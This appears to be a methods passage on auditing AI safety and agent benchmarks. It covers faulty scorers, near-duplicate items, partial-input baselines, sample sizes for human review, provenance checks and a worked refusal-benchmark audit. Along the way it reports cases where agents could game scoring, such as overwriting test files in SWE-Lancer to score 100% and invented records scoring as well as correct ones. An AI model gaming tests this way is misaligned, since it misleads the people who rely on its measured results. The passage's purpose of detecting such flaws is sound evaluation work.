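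Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested the scorer of ComtradeBench, in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones, because the scorer checked the report but not whether the records were correct. Pairing the correct records with a report that contradicted them lowered the score by 0.398.

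Reference solutions also reveal tasks that no longer work. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, which lowered one agent's measured success rate on the browser section by 28 percentage points. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes 4.7% of recorded failures to broken tasks and recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release. A team adopting an old benchmark has the same reason to replay a sample.

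This check covers only the cases someone thinks to try. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving anything. Submitting blank answers and reference solutions would not have revealed that. A scoring script can also mark every obvious case correctly and still misgrade ordinary answers.

### A second scoring rule

If the team has stored the model's outputs, it can score the same text with a different kind of rule, such as a judge if the first rule was a phrase list. If two pass/fail rules disagree on 20 of 200 outputs, one of them is wrong each time, so together they make at least 20 errors. Reading those 20 outputs is a quick way to learn which rule to trust.

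*Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a typical case where a model correctly refused a request but was marked wrong because its wording did not match the grader's text pattern. A judge would probably have disagreed with that result, which would have drawn attention to the answer.

Applying a second scoring rule can also overturn a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a prediction about a stress test, and the results from their chosen scorer confirmed it. The effect disappeared when they compared the same runs with the true records.

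Rescoring can't fix a flaw in how the outputs were produced. In ComtradeBench, the software around the model handled the hard steps, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicate records, so seven models tied under both the old scorer and the new one. Differences appeared only when the models had to do these steps themselves and the scorer compared their records with the true ones. Scores for eight models then ranged from 0 to 0.974.

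Two scoring rules can also share a mistake, as the jailbreak judges did when they were unanimous but wrong. And having several scores makes it tempting to publish only the best one. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists choosing a metric after seeing the results as a bad practice. A team can avoid this by naming its main rule beforehand and publishing the other scores too.

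### Near-duplicates

A program compares every pair of items in the benchmark, then compares the benchmark with any data used to develop the method under test. A set of 200 items has 19,900 pairs, which a computer can compare in seconds.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, breaks each question into overlapping strings of eight characters. For two questions with string sets A and B, the similarity is the number of shared strings divided by the number that occur in either:

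J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With a cutoff of 0.80, 38 of the 200 harm-related questions were redundant, all from one collection of questions about laboratory protocols. *FUSE* concludes that, because only 162 distinct questions remain, a margin of error based on 200 is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

That factor is right if the team drops the copies. If it keeps them, the loss can be much larger, because the biggest groups (of 12, 9 and 7 questions) have extra weight in the average. In the worst case, a model always succeeds on every question in a group or fails on every one. The effective sample size is then 200² / (m₁² + m₂² + …), where m₁, m₂ and so on are the group sizes. With the published group sizes this is 40,000 / 486, or about 82, and the margin of error is too narrow by a factor of 1.56.

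The cutoff is a matter of judgment. Using school math problems as a reference, Golchin and Wetter suggest that about 85% of the items in a good dataset should be unique. AdvBench came near that only at a cutoff of 0.99.

Similarity cutoffs don't transfer well between studies. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) merged AdvBench with HarmBench, StrongREJECT and 30 new requests, and kept 360 of AdvBench's 520 requests after removing near-duplicates at a cutoff of 0.85. Golchin and Wetter had found only about 11% of AdvBench unique at 0.85. The results differ partly because a count of unique requests excludes both requests in a similar pair, while a filter keeps one. The studies may also have measured similarity differently. A team should therefore read some pairs just above and below its cutoff before deleting anything.

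Comparisons of this kind cannot reveal whether a model trained on the items. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial substitute by searching the web for each multiple-choice question and its answer. It found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. In a validation test, people confirmed 86% of the items it flagged, but it missed many others that they could find.

### Partial-input baselines

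A partial-input baseline tests whether a model could score well without information the task is supposed to require. The team hides that information, then measures how far a simple rule or model beats chance. It might hide the question in a multiple-choice test, the image in a visual test, or everything but the first word of the prompt in a harm-detection test.

Testing a dataset by giving a model only part of each input became prominent in research on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) cites two 2018 studies in which models predicted the label from the second sentence alone. Other researchers had models answer reading comprehension items with either the passage or the question removed.

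The best way to find cues that give away the answer is to try crude rules first, such as choosing the longest option, and then train a classifier on part of the data and test it on the rest. Prompting a model without training it can miss these cues. When researchers only prompted models with the answer options, GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of the common-sense test HellaSwag, seemed to give away less than the original. But after Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. On MMMU Pro, which has ten options per question, their method reached 51% without the image or the question.

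As with TruthfulQA, a high score doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for reasoning models. Balepur and colleagues give an example with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. One model might pick the can because it is the only drink, while another might infer that the unseen question is probably about recycling.

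One check has three models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags an item if the models choose correctly but guess the wrong question. On 271 items that people had labeled, the best single model agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, compared with 64% for never flagging anything. That is accurate enough to decide which items to read first, but not to delete items automatically.

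A team can check whether the models under test rely on a cue by editing the cue without changing the substance. If a model's answers change, it was relying on the cue.

A low score from a model that sees only part of the input can also be misleading. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), researchers hid one code word in each of two sentences. Neither word alone identified the label, but the two together did. A model that saw one sentence could only guess, while a model that saw both could get every label right without understanding either.

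Repeating the check after any repair is worthwhile, because a repair can introduce new flaws. Balepur and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with extra wrong options written by a language model, had gained implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer.

### A random sample and how large it must be

People can find faults that no program was written to look for. Two readers independently examine each sampled item, its label and the mark the scoring rule gave a model's answer, then discuss any disagreements. The sample must be random, because the first rows of a file may all come from one source, and items that a program flagged reveal little about the other items.

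Suppose 5% of a large benchmark's items are faulty. The chance that one random item is sound is 0.95, and the chance that n are all sound is 0.95ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one faulty item is therefore 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For this to be at least 95%:

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

So the team needs 59 items. The same calculation gives the sample size for other fault rates.

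| Share of items that are faulty | Items needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Dividing 3 by the fault rate gives the approximate number of items a team must read for a 95% chance of meeting a fault, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For a 99% chance at a fault rate of 5%, the team needs 90 items. A small benchmark requires slightly fewer, since readers never draw the same item twice. If 10 of 200 items are faulty, 51 are enough for a 95% chance.

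A benchmark can contain faulty items even if a sample has none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the "rule of three" for the same problem in drug trials. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. If a sample of 59 items has no faults, that limit is about 5%, so a benchmark of 1,000 items could still contain about 50 faulty ones.

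The same guide recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. If readers notice only 70% of the faulty items they see, a true rate of 5% looks like 3.5%, and the team needs 85 items instead of 59. Faults may also be concentrated in one topic, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 12 of the 59 items are about biology and all 12 are sound, as many as 22% of the benchmark's biology items could still be faulty. This figure comes from the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is more accurate than 3/n for such a small sample.

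Finding one fault is also much easier than estimating how common faults are. Readers would need to check about 460 items to estimate a 5% fault rate to within two percentage points. If they make the same mistake as the original labelers, they will miss it however many items they check.

### Provenance

To trace provenance, the team finds the first release of each part of the benchmark, including the items, labels, split, preprocessing code and scoring rule. The team then compares each release with the copy it is using. For MATH, a few lines of code comparing the 12,000-problem training file with the original test set would have found the 4,500 shared problems.

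Checking what a dataset was originally for is as important as checking the original file. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

The eight hours in the table come from a study by Chu and colleagues, who spent more than 220 person-hours trying to run safety benchmark code from 27 public repositories, with two testers for each. Even the code that worked took about two hours on average to debug and run. A team that repairs the code should publish its fixes.

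Tracing a file to its source can't reveal an unreported error that was there from the start. Before 2019, a researcher who traced the COMPAS file would have reached ProPublica's own release, which already contained the wrong cutoff.

### New splits

A team that plans to train or tune something on the data should also re-split it so that all items from one source, author or period fall on the same side. Fomin's detectors show why the source matters. Splitting by author tests whether a model has learned the writing habits of the people who wrote the training items. Splitting by date would have exposed the COMPAS error, because everyone in the file who was screened after April 1, 2014 had reoffended.

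The time this check takes depends on what the team trains. Training a simple classifier on stored activations takes minutes for each source left out, while fine-tuning a large model 18 times could take days. A team with little computing power can limit the check to the two or three sources that differ most from the rest.

A new split can't reveal a cue that all the sources share, and its results are hard to interpret when each source has only one label. If a team only wants to test existing chatbots, it can skip the retraining and report the score for each source separately.

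### A worked audit

A hypothetical team builds a refusal benchmark from two older sets. It takes 100 harmful requests from Set A and 100 alarming-sounding but harmless requests from Set B. A good model should give no harmful help with the first group and should answer the second. The team tests one model and reuses Set A's list of refusal phrases to score the responses. It counts 80 of the harmful requests as refused and 92 of the harmless ones as answered.

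Testing the phrase list on replies whose correct labels are known would reveal that it counts a blank reply as compliance. Four of the model's replies to harmful requests are blank because a filter blocked them. Counting these as refusals raises the first score to 84 out of 100.

A judge, used as a second scoring rule, scores ten replies differently from the phrase list. In four, the model didn't refuse a harmful request but gave no usable help. The judge classifies the other six as polite refusals of harmless requests, which the phrase list missed. The judge's scores are therefore 88 and 86.

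Twenty-five of the harmful requests are near-copies of others, and the model refused all 25. Without them, the model's score falls to 59 out of 75 under the phrase list and 63 out of 75 under the judge.

The partial-input check uses a rule that is given only the first word and last punctuation mark of each prompt. The rule labels prompts that end in a question mark harmless and all others harmful, and it is right for 163 of the 175 prompts (93%). The team then rewrites 20 refused harmful requests as questions and 20 harmless ones as instructions. The model now helps with two of the harmful requests and still answers all the harmless ones it answered before. Wording seems to matter a little, but 20 requests are too few to measure the effect well.

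Two readers examine all ten disputed replies and 59 chosen at random from the other 165. They agree with the judge on eight of the ten disputes, three about harmful requests and five about harmless ones. They also find one reply that both rules had marked as a refusal although it went on to give harmful help. Two of the sampled "harmful" requests are about a drug that is legal where the team's users live.

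**Provenance.** The team traces those two labels to a policy written for another country and finds three more requests with the same problem. The model had answered all five, so both rules had counted them as failures. The team removes them, leaving 70 harmful requests. It also learns that Set B's makers kept only prompts that their own model answered, so the benchmark may understate how often other models refuse harmless requests.

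A new split by source would also split the data by label, because each source has only one label. The team can still use the benchmark to test chatbots, but adds a warning against training detectors on it.

| Stage | Harmful requests, phrase list | Harmful requests, judge | Harmless requests, phrase list | Harmless requests, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As inherited | 80% | – | 92% | – |
| Blanks corrected, judge added | 84% | 88% | 92% | 86% |
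| Near-copies removed | 79% | 84% | 92% | 86% |
| Five wrong labels removed | 84% | 90% | 92% | 86% |

With the readers' decisions included, the model gave no harmful help for 61 of 70 harmful requests (87%) and answered 87 of 100 harmless ones (87%). The team should report these best estimates with the range between the two rules, which is 84% to 90% for harmful requests and 86% to 92% for harmless ones.

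It should also report the 95% intervals that reflect the limited number of prompts, 77% to 93% and 79% to 92%. These are wider than the ranges between the rules, so a five-point difference from another paper's score would mean little. The original 80% and 92% belong in an appendix, for comparison with studies that used the same phrase list on the same prompts.

The readers saw only 59 of the 165 undisputed replies and found one error that both rules had made. At that rate, the other 106 would contain about two more.

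A single average would have hidden most of these changes, because the model handled 86% of all prompts correctly before the audit and 87% after it.

### How published checklists compare

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues is the closest published match to these checks. It covers whether an automatic solver can complete each task, whether the scoring accepts guesses or lists of every possible answer, and whether a judge agrees with people. They applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it, and seven, not all the same ones, had unreliable scoring.

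They then used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit known flaws in websites. One scoring rule looked for a SLEEP command in the database log, although the command could appear there without running. That rule alone had inflated success rates by 32.5 percentage points. This before-and-after result is the best evidence for any of the checklists, but the same team wrote the checklist and applied it. An expert without the checklist might have found the same faults.

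The checklist by Yu and colleagues is broader and mainly covers what a safety benchmark should document, including which risks it leaves out, whose values define harm, how severe each outcome is and which version of the judge produced the scores. Other items call for confidence intervals and tests with reworded prompts. The checklist has no items on near-duplicates, partial inputs or known answers, so a benchmark could satisfy it and still have the faults in the invented team's phrase list.

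Yu and colleagues tried their checklist on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. They found that it reported an 89% refusal rate without a confidence interval and did not fully record the judge's settings. This shows that reviewers can use the checklist to find gaps in a real benchmark, but not that filling them would make the scores more accurate.

Chu and colleagues offer a checklist for people who release benchmark code. It recommends fixed software versions, a small runnable example, installation and data guides, ethical warnings and regular maintenance. Following it would make provenance much easier to trace. Their tests documented the problems the checklist is meant to prevent, and most of the 42 researchers they surveyed expected at least runnable code with a small example. Chu and colleagues did not test whether following the checklist improves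 benchmarks.

None of these three papers compares teams that used its checklist with teams that did not. All seven checks can expose faults that researchers have documented in real benchmarks, but their miss rates are mostly unknown. The sample-size rule follows from probability theory if the sample is random and the readers recognize faults. The choice of 5% as the rate worth detecting, the similarity cutoffs and the order of the checks are judgments.

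### Can a small team afford this?

A small team that reuses benchmarks because it is short of time may still be able to run some of these checks. By the estimates in the first table, the four quickest take about eight hours, or one working day, and the first six take about three days. A team with only one hour should feed known answers into the scoring script, because a broken script can invalidate every result.

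The easiest checks are not always the most valuable. A team that trains a prompt-attack detector, for example, should run the new-split check before the easier ones. Even before that, ten minutes spent reading the benchmark's list of reported problems may reveal that someone has already found the fault.

Human labeling is the hardest step to do with limited resources. The six-hour estimate assumes that two ordinary readers need three minutes per item, but judging whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous requires an expert. A team that can get only 20 such items labeled should still do so. If it finds no faults, it can report that up to 14% of the items may be faulty, which is more useful to readers than an unstated assumption that none are.

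Teams can also share the work of auditing a benchmark. If the first team publishes the items it removed, its scoring tests and its human labels, the next team can spend its time on the items nobody has read.
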